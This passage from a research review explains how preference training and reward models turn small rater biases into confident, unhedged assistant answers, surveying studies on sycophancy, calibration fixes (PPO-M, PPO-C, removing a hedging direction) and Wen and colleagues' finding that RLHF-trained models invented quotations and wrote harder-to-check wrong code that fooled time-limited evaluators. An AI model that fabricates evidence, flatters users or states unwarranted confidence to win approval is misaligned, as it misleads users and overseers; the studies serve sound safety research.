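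The best-known example of a small preference growing large is the preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human ratings of answers to general questions. The ratings favoured longer answers only slightly, but reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. When the researchers tripled the drift penalty, answers averaged 120 tokens. The direction of this change fits the formula, but the stronger penalty also held back other improvements. In simulated ratings, the model trained with it won only 45% of comparisons with the one trained normally.

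Part of that growth happened before reinforcement learning began. The reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, although the raters only slightly preferred longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also concludes that standard pipelines can magnify subtle patterns in the data. The bonus $b$ that a reward model learns may therefore be larger than the raters' choices imply, or smaller if the model does not detect tone.

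The scale of the rewards matters as much as $\beta$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can therefore mean strong pressure in one project and weak pressure in another. The worked examples assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. If developers rescale the rewards before reinforcement learning, they change the exponent.

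Leading models go through many rounds of training, which could add to the effect. If a second round starts from the first round's model and measures drift from there, the ideal odds of a confident answer rise 7.4-fold twice, or 55-fold in all. A model that began by answering confidently 50% of the time would then do so 98% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how, when new ratings are collected during training, features with too high a reward become more common in the answers people rate and the alternatives disappear. Once a model has almost stopped hedging, few new pairs contain a hedged answer, so even unbiased raters would have little opportunity to correct it.

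### A bonus from missed errors

Even raters who care only about accuracy, not confident wording, can rate confident answers too highly if the tone makes them miss errors.

In an example with invented numbers, a model's answers are right 60% of the time, whatever their tone. Raters approve every right answer and any wrong answer whose error they miss. They catch 50% of the errors in hedged answers but only 30% in confident ones.

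| Out of 100 answers | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, error missed, approved | 20 | 28 |
| Wrong, error caught, rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Total approved | 80 | 88 |

A confident tone raises approval by eight points without improving accuracy. To gain the same eight points while still hedging, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 76%, which is much harder to learn than removing hedges.

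The advantage also appears in side-by-side comparisons. Suppose raters compare a confident answer with a hedged one, judge each independently, and pick at random when they would approve both or neither. They would choose the confident answer 54% of the time. That preference equals a tone bonus of 0.16 points, which is enough to raise the ideal model's share of confident answers from 50% to 83% at $\beta=0.1$.

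If raters simply like confident wording, confidence earns the same bonus whether an answer is right or wrong. In the missed-error example, confidence helps only wrong answers, because raters approve right ones anyway. The advantage equals the error rate multiplied by the 20-point difference in detection, which is two points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 14 points for one that is right 30% of the time. Training would therefore push hardest towards confidence on the subjects where the model makes the most mistakes, provided the reward model can recognise those subjects.

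### When does training amplify a behaviour?

In real training, confident and hedged answers also differ in accuracy, length and content. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that doesn't require matched answers. They use it to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the notation used here, the ideal model's share of answers that show a behaviour changes by

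$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p_1m_1+(1-p_1)m_0}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that show the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over the rest. The behaviour becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and less common if it is smaller. The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is greatest at 50% and close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, so there is little room for change where its habits are already fixed.

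When the drift penalty is strong, a simpler condition applies, and the behaviour spreads if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to the ratings. They take all pairs in which only one answer agrees with the user, convert the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreement has a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

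The study doesn't test tone, so applying it to confident answers is an inference. The mathematics still applies, because the proof covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. Whether the condition holds for tone has to be checked for each reward model and the answers it scores. If it holds on a prompt, ideal training will make the model answer that prompt more confidently.

Weak and strong training on the same ratings can move a model's confidence in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hedged answers to a question all earn a reward of zero. Of the confident answers, 90% beat the hedged ones 55% of the time, and the other 10% are blunders that win only 10% of the time. Confident answers win slightly more than half of all comparisons, yet their average reward is negative (-0.04) because the blunders lose so often. Weak training would make confident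 answers slightly less common. Under stronger training, at $\beta=0.1$, the blunders almost vanish, the other confident answers gain 7.4-fold relative to hedged ones, and the confident share rises from 50% to 87%. A developer who saw hedging increase in a cautious trial run could therefore see it collapse when training is stronger.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often the condition holds for sycophancy. For each of several thousand prompts, many of which contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had another model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher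 on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

This supports the general mechanism, but tone may have affected the experiment's results. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user and not to admit that the user could be wrong. They acknowledge that those answers may have been more assertive and less hedged, and that reward models may score this style higher whether or not an answer agrees with the user.

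The condition also applies regardless of why confident answers get more reward. Training favours the tone even if those answers get more reward only because they are more often right, so a model becoming more assertive after RLHF doesn't prove that its raters liked assertiveness.

### Models that can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones

A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose raters give a confident right answer 10 out of 10, a hedged right answer 8, a hedged wrong answer 4 and a confident wrong answer 2. These invented scores reward and penalize confidence equally, adding two points when the answer is right and subtracting two when it is wrong. The model again answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

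The table compares raters who catch every error with raters who catch 50% of errors in hedged answers and 30% in confident ones. When raters miss an error, they score the answer as if it were right.

| How the model hedges | Average score if raters catch every error | Average score if raters miss errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges only the 40 wrong answers | 7.60 | 8.40 |
| Hedges 40 answers at random | 6.64 | 8.30 |
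| Hedges nothing | 6.80 | 9.04 |

With raters who catch every error, a model that can tell which of its answers are wrong loses 0.8 points by dropping its hedges, while a model that can't tell gains 0.16. Most of the second model's answers are right, so its hedges fall on right answers more often than on wrong ones. Each hedge therefore lowers its expected score by the same amount, and it scores highest by removing them all. If only 40% of its answers were right, it would score highest by hedging every answer.

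A model could learn to sound equally sure of every answer even if its raters made no mistakes and had no bias towards confidence. This could happen simply because they score each answer separately, which does not reward a consistent warning about the model's overall accuracy. To fix this, the model would need some internal signal that separates likely errors from likely successes, and training would have to connect its hedges to that signal.

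When raters miss errors, they remove the incentive to use such a signal honestly. In the last column, a wrong answer scores an average of 7.6 when confident and 6.0 when hedged, so sounding confident raises the score even on answers that the model could identify as wrong. Both models now score highest without hedges, though the one that hedges at random still gains slightly more from dropping them (0.74 points against 0.64).

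Real models fall between these two cases. The hedges in Zhou and colleagues' tests carried some information, since hedged answers were right only 32% of the time, less often than confident ones. If raters caught every error and scored as in this example, hedging would raise the expected score of any answer with less than an even chance of being right, so hedges like those would be worth keeping. They would not be worth keeping if raters missed errors at the invented rates.

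## Do reward models penalise doubt and pass this on in training?

Preference tuning can turn a small bonus for confident wording into a strong habit, but only if the reward model gives such a bonus and the model in training has a chance to earn it. Leng and colleagues tested both conditions for verbalised confidence, which models stated as a score from 0 to 10. They also trained models on corrected and uncorrected rewards, and this comparison is the most direct evidence so far that the way a reward model scores confidence affects how much confidence the trained model expresses.

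### The same answer with a high or a low score

RewardBench is a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models, which should give the chosen answer in each pair the higher reward. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to each prompt and a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each answer. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and compared rewards in four arrangements.

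| Arrangement | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score |
| Reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Chosen only | Chosen, high score | Same text, low score |
| Rejected only | Rejected, high score | Same text, low score |

Leng and colleagues report detailed results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a chat model whose implicit reward they calculated from its probabilities. Both models usually gave the chosen answer the higher reward in the original arrangement, but gave it to the rejected answer much more often in the reversed one. When the two texts were identical except for the score, both models gave the higher reward to the text with the high score, whether it was a chosen or a rejected answer. The other reward models they tested had the same bias to varying degrees.

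A reward model can reasonably prefer high confidence scores on chosen answers, because good answers deserve confidence. The evidence of bias comes from the rejected answers, where the model should prefer low confidence scores if the answers are poor. But a rejected answer is only worse than the one it was paired with, and may still be right. For example, one rejected answer gives reasonable advice on cleaning a car, so a score of "Confidence: 2" would not suit it.

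The instruction also matters. When the researchers left it out and simply added the scores, the bias was in the same direction but smaller.

### Stated confidence before and after preference tuning

If reward models favour high confidence scores, preference tuning should push models to state them. Leng and colleagues compared two publicly available models with the versions they were trained from. One was a Llama 3 8B model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO.

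On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning gave a fairly wide range of scores. After preference tuning, the scores clustered near the top of the scale. The researchers report the same pattern on five other datasets.

This comparison can't show why the scores rose. Preference tuning often makes models more accurate too, so part of the increase could be justified. Before-and-after comparisons also don't always find worse calibration. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, describes a 2023 finding that numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF, although the models' internal probabilities became worse calibrated.

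### Two ways to correct the reward

A better test is to change how the reward treats confidence, retrain the model, and see whether its confidence changes. Leng and colleagues did this in two ways.

The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of 12 public datasets, where possible keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality. They attached a random high score $h$ and a random low score $l$ to both the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The retraining then minimises

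$$-\log P\bigl((y_c,h)\succ(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log P\bigl((y_r,l)\succ(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The first term teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers, and the second teaches it to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. Each comparison is between two copies of the same answer, so the retraining does not directly change which answers count as good.

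The retraining worked as intended on rejected answers, for which the corrected reward models favoured low scores. But their preference for high scores on chosen answers weakened.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and calculates

$$r_{\text{new}}=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

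Here $s$ is the stated confidence divided by ten, and $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The running average $\bar r$ stands for the quality of a typical recent answer. After each batch, the new average is 10% of that batch's mean reward plus 90% of the old average.

In the main experiments $w$ was 2, which simplifies the formula to $r_{\text{new}}=\bar r+2s(\hat r-\bar r)$. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward for a better-than-average answer and lowers it for a worse-than-average one. Suppose the running average is 1. A reward of 2 becomes 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A reward of 0 becomes -0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

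Neither method checks whether answers are correct. PPO-M treats chosen answers as deserving confidence and PPO-C does the same for answers with above-average rewards, so both would encourage confidence in a wrong answer that raters preferred or the reward model scored highly. PPO-C's expected reward is also linear in $s$, so instead of stating exact probabilities, a model that maximised it would state full confidence when an answer's expected reward was above average and zero confidence otherwise.

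### Calibration and accuracy after training

Leng and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained each in four ways, always with 20,480 prompts:

- Plain PPO used the original reward model, and the researchers did not add requests for confidence scores to the prompts.
- PPO with confidence prompts also used the original reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score.
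- PPO-M used these same prompts with the retrained reward model.
- PPO-C used prompts of this kind with the original reward model and the adjusted reward.

The tables show the results when the models had to answer without reasoning first. The first number in each cell is the expected calibration error and the second is the accuracy, both in percent. The last row is a simple average of the six tests.

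**Llama3-8B**

| Test | Fine-tuned only | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 / 12.2 | 88.4 / 11.0 | 89.5 / 10.5 | 83.9 / 11.9 | 80.3 / 10.5 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 9.3 / 87.3 | 6.8 / 91.1 | 9.6 / 90.4 | 2.7 / 89.8 | 3.2 / 90.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 / 71.8 | 17.3 / 76.4 | 22.2 / 77.5 | 12.1 / 77.1 | 4.6 / 77.0 |
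| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 / 41.1 | 42.5 / 46.5 | 54.8 / 44.1 | 39.9 / 47.0 | 34.9 / 44.6 |
| Object counting | 50.5 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 49.1 | 49.7 / 50.3 | 47.9 / 50.5 | 44.1 / 50.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 / 48.0 | 40.8 / 50.5 | 49.5 / 50.1 | 38.5 / 50.2 | 33.2 / 48.0 |
| Average | 42.6 / 51.5 | 41.1 / 54.1 | 45.9 / 53.8 | 37.5 / 54.4 | 33.4 / 53.6 |

**Mistral-7B**

| Test | Fine-tuned only | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
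|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.3 / 9.0 | 86.8 / 9.7 | 88.5 / 8.8 | 79.6 / 10.2 | 81.6 / 8.5 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 9.5 / 88.2 | 9.7 / 89.0 | 11.2 / 88.5 | 1.1 / 88.8 | 4.0 / 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 / 77.4 | 17.7 / 77.5 | 17.7 / 77.6 | 11.6 / 76.3 | 13.1 / 75.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 33.1 / 57.0 | 33.4 / 58.3 | 32.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 60.7 | 26.8 / 58.9 |
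| Object counting | 50.8 / 49.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 | 51.2 / 48.8 | 42.5 / 48.3 | 49.5 / 48.4 |
| Professional knowledge | 41.3 / 50.3 | 43.0 / 49.9 | 45.7 / 48.7 | 37.2 / 50.2 | 36.9 / 50.5 |
| Average | 39.6 / 55.2 | 40.1 / 55.7 | 41.1 / 55.4 | 32.7 / 55.7 | 35.3 / 55.1 |

Plain PPO changed calibration very little. The researchers summarise it as making calibration worse, but Llama3-8B's calibration error fell on four of the six tests, partly because the model became more accurate. One likely reason for the small effect is that the training prompts did not normally ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's preference for high scores had little chance to affect training.

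With confidence prompts and the original reward model, Llama3-8B's average calibration error rose to 45.9%. The table understates how much its behaviour changed. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For Llama3-8B, this sum averages 94.1% after fine-tuning, 95.2% after plain PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence prompts. After PPO with confidence prompts, the model must have rated its confidence ten out of ten almost every time, even on mathematics questions, where about 90% of its answers were wrong.

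Mistral-7B changed less, from 94.7% to 96.5%. Its training had a lower learning rate and started with a drift penalty five times as strong, which would limit how far a bias in the reward could move the model. The two were also trained with different reward models, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference.

### The effect of changing only the reward

PPO with confidence prompts is an ablation of PPO-M, meaning a run that leaves out one component to measure its effect. Both runs use the same starting model, prompts and training settings, and only the reward model differs. Training on these prompts with the original reward model made calibration worse on average, so practice at stating confidence does not by itself explain why PPO-M improved calibration.

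The corrected reward model produced a lower error than the original in all 12 comparisons. The average error fell by 8.4 percentage points for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, while accuracy barely changed. The result was similar when Mistral-7B reasoned before answering, with the error on CommonsenseQA falling from 20.6% to 11.6%.

Results from PPO-C support the same conclusion, because a stronger correction had a larger effect. Llama3-8B's average error fell to 41.0% with $w$ set to 0.5, 37.0% with $w$ at 1 and 33.4% with $w$ at 2. Over the same range, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, fell slightly from 8.03 to 7.87.

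Together, these results are good evidence that a model's stated confidence depends on how the reward treats confidence. However, they concern changes that researchers made on purpose, not the effect of human raters.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. Leng and colleagues report one result for each setting and don't measure variation between repeated runs. When they raised the share of prompts that asked for confidence from a quarter to a half, PPO-M's error on TruthfulQA rose from 39.9% to 44.5%, and when they used all single-turn prompts it fell to 34.4%. The correction did little when they also retrained the reward model on ordinary preference comparisons at the same time. Llama3-8B's average error was then 45.3%, almost as high as with no correction. Combining PPO-M with PPO-C gave 43.6%, worse than either method alone.

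A lower calibration error also didn't mean the models were better at recognising their own mistakes. A separate measure in the study is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. For Llama3-8B, the average was 0.55 after fine-tuning, 0.51 with confidence prompts and the original reward model, and 0.56 with PPO-M. For Mistral-7B, PPO-M lowered it from 0.55 to 0.52, even though this model had the smallest calibration error. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from stating lower confidence overall. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama3-8B tended to give a score of 10 after plain PPO and 9 after PPO-M.

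Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M comparisons to the DPO training rule. As a control, they gave the same models ordinary DPO training on the same answers, without confidence scores. The corrected version had a lower average error than the control for a Llama3-8B model (32.9% against 48.8%) and for Mistral-7B (26.4% against 32.5%). The control had already reduced Mistral-7B's error from 39.5% to 32.5%, so training on more pairs explained about half of the total improvement. On SciQ, however, the correction made Mistral-7B's calibration worse.

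### Hedged answers in five reward models

Users rarely see a confidence score, so a test of everyday tone has to express confidence in words. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", each followed by the same answer. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier test by Zhou and colleagues, which gave the reward model only the opening phrases.

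They tested five reward models. Three from the company Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) were close to the best publicly available. The fifth, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, is older and weaker. The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and school mathematics.

The researchers first defined how a reward model that is capable of the task should rank four versions of an answer:

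$$r(\text{correct})\;\ge\; r(\text{hedged correct})\;\ge\; r(\text{hedged wrong})\;\ge\; r(\text{wrong})$$

A reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one, however each is worded. Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, as it should when a rater knows the answer.

None of the five models followed this order reliably. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the original reward model and the second is for a corrected version. The first two columns of results are simple averages over the four datasets.

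| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → -3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → -1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
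| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led a public ranking of reward models, scored a hedged correct answer below an unhedged wrong one more than half the time.

A reward model can reasonably prefer an unhedged wrong answer if it fails to detect the error. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions by whether each reward model could pick out the correct answer when no answer was hedged. They then checked whether it preferred the hedged or unhedged version of the correct answer.

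The four newer models preferred the plain version 95% to 99% of the time on questions they got right. On questions they got wrong, they still preferred it 74% to 94% of the time, although a reward model should favour the hedged version there because it has scored the correct answer too low. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on the PlausibleQA dataset, where it usually preferred the hedged version of answers it had ranked too low. Elsewhere, the penalty on hedging mostly did not depend on whether doubt was appropriate.

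DeBERTa's penalty looks small partly because its accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had little to lose. It also preferred plain wording less strongly than the newer models did. The newer models may detect hedges more reliably, or their training data may favour confident answers more. If the penalty came directly from human ratings and faded as developers improved their data, it should be smaller in the newer models.

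### Removing the hedging direction

The corrected versions in the table come from a change inside the reward models. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the activation $h$. Fein and colleagues collected activations for hedged and plain answers to the same questions, averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector $p$ is a "hedging direction", the way an activation moves when an answer is hedged.

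They then removed the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the direction completely. In many reward models, the final reward is a weighted sum of the activation, $r=v\cdot h$, where $v$ is a fixed list of weights, so the removal changes the reward by $-\alpha(p\cdot h)(v\cdot p)$. Suppose $v\cdot p$ is -0.8, and $p\cdot h$ is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for the plain version. The hedged answer then scores 1.6 points lower than the plain one along this direction, and removing the direction eliminates that difference.

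The method requires no retraining, and it almost eliminated the accuracy penalty in the four newer models. It also made their treatment of hedges more sensible. When a newer model had ranked the answers correctly, it still preferred the plain version of the correct answer, but only 63% to 72% of the time. When it had ranked them wrongly, the figure was 33% to 48%. The models seem to have had useful information about which answers deserved doubt, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

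The correction sometimes overshot. Afterwards, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 83% of the time on MMLU, the dataset of academic questions, but about half the time on PlausibleQA and the mathematics questions.

Fein and colleagues also checked whether a direction found with one stock phrase affects more varied text. On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% both before and after they removed the direction. In 257 cases, the corrected and original reward models preferred different answers. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each of these answers expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 3.29 for the answers the corrected models preferred and 2.40 for those the original models preferred. The direction is therefore related to doubt in general, although the difference is modest.

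A separate test used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, much as Leng and colleagues had used numbers. The researchers measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred for a correct answer and the model's ability to identify that answer. Removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. That model's response to confidence labels apparently contained useful information as well as bias, so removing all of it did harm.

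### Does the penalty reach the trained model?

Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants with their original or corrected reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later study by several of the same researchers, used one of the originals, Skywork-Llama-8B, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedges heavily. The researchers ran the training with four random seeds, and the trained model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level.

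A biased reward model therefore doesn't always produce a more confident assistant. The starting model had already been trained as an assistant, so earlier training may have removed most of the hedges that this reward model could penalise. The training prompts were also general and probably seldom required the model to state its confidence. That second explanation would fit the small effect of plain PPO in Leng and colleagues' experiments, where confidence rose sharply only when the training prompts included a request to state it.

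The bias could still take effect when another part of the training changed. When the researchers subtracted reward for each extra token to keep answers short, the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. They argue that the model could no longer earn reward easily through longer answers, so it was pushed towards expressing more confidence. Developers often correct for length, so testing the reward model alone could fail to predict how the finished assistant will behave.

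Both of these training studies measured stated confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence on ordinary wording. After DPO on preferences from an AI judge, a model that describes images used "seems to" about four times as often. This suggests that preference data can change how often a model hedges, although in this case it increased hedging.

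### Do reward models learn the penalty from people?

Leng and colleagues point out that the datasets used to train reward models generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that give one. The reward models therefore can't have copied their preference for high confidence scores directly from human ratings, and must have extended a pattern from other text. They may have learned from human ratings that people prefer answers worded without doubt, or they may associate a low confidence score with poor work because their underlying language models learned that association from the web.

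Verbal hedges appear in preference data, but AI systems often supply the labels. The Skywork models learned from 26 million preference pairs, and their developers describe the selection process as "human-AI synergy". If these models penalise hedging, the penalty could come from the people, the AI systems that helped label the data, or the way the two were combined.

Reward models can pick up a pattern of hedging that nobody intended to teach. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained a reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, using 1,000 artificial pairs. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedges. After training, the correlation between how strongly the reward model preferred an answer and how many more hedges it contained rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The politer answers were also longer and often included exclamation marks,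 so hedging may not be the only feature behind the change. The result still suggests that reward models can learn either to favour doubt or to penalise it, depending on the data.

Reward models can also rely on a feature much more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that the surface features it studied had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences and -0.12 with human preferences. The researchers traced this to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. A reward model's strong penalty on hedging is therefore poor evidence that the people who rated the answers disliked hedging as strongly.

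To show that human ratings make assistants sound sure, researchers would need to train matched models on human preference data with and without the bias. For example, they could take a set of human-rated pairs and make a second version in which chosen and rejected answers contain hedges equally often but differ as much as before in accuracy and length. They would then train the same starting model on each version and count the hedges in each trained model's ordinary answers, without asking for confidence scores. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest is the ablation by Leng and colleagues, which changed the reward for confidence scores after the reward model had learned its preferences.

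## Does training for approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Leng and colleagues measured how much confidence trained models stated, but didn't test whether people believed the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. People accepted more of the answers given after training, although hardly any more of them were right, and they accepted wrong answers far more often. Other researchers later re-examined the code and found that, in most of the reading examples, the model could not have worked out the right answer.

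### Judging answers against the clock

In the reading task, a model got a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers screened for accuracy by the researchers, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

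In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether it was actually correct. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

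The researchers trained the reading model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model that predicted human judgements of arguments about reading questions, and the other from a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The test-based reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63).

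| Setting | Change in approval | Change in accuracy | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | -1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting, so the comparison does not depend on which questions the model failed.

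Evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had simply become more generous, they would have accepted more right answers too. Subtracting the reported change in error from the reported change in approval gives a rough estimate of the effect of right answers, because accepted wrong answers count towards both. By this estimate, acceptance of right answers rose by only two or three points with the general reward, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than 23. In programming, acceptance of right answers hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, it fell by nine or ten points, and evaluators ended up accepting wrong answers more often than right ones.

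Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was right at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted 50% as a rejection. Some of the rise in false positives could therefore come from people who moved from "not sure" to "probably right". In the reading task, though, more evaluators were completely sure of wrong answers after training. In the programming task, the increase in confidence in wrong answers was mostly at 75%.

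The evaluators seemed to be making an effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it rests on ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold.

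Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, this training did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The control suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, since reinforcement learning alone did not have the same effect.

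### Better evidence, or a surer tone?

The researchers used evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out how the trained models had misled the evaluators. In the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence invented before training was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. The earlier version offered general reasoning about publishing costs. The trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and benefits of billions of dollars a year to national economies. An evaluator cited these statistics as a reason to agree, although they have no bearing on publishers' income.

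The trained model also argued more consistently. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending another, which revealed the mistake. After training, it usually stuck to one answer, and its faulty causal reasoning was harder to notice. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so even an evaluator who checked the quotation could be misled.

On programming problems, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For one problem, the earlier model's program put its faulty logic in a short function where evaluators could easily find it, while the trained model's program used nested loops and no helper function. The trained model's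 program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained model also made fewer crude mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement, but it removes a useful warning sign, because evaluators often looked for those mistakes first.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the tone of a fixed argument, so their study doesn't show how much a confident tone contributed to these results. Tone can't explain the programming result, because a program has no hedges to remove. In the open-access example, both versions open with the same hedge, "I think Answer B is right", but the argument after it became more persuasive with training. Hosking and colleagues found that raters report fewer errors in assertive answers, and the trained reading model may have benefited from this, because invented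 statistics can make a text sound authoritative.

### Stories cut off after a few hundred words

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the study's reading task with the general reward, using the original code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in ICLR's blog track. They got a similar pattern, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

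They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that reads the passage and tries to answer should choose each letter about equally often.

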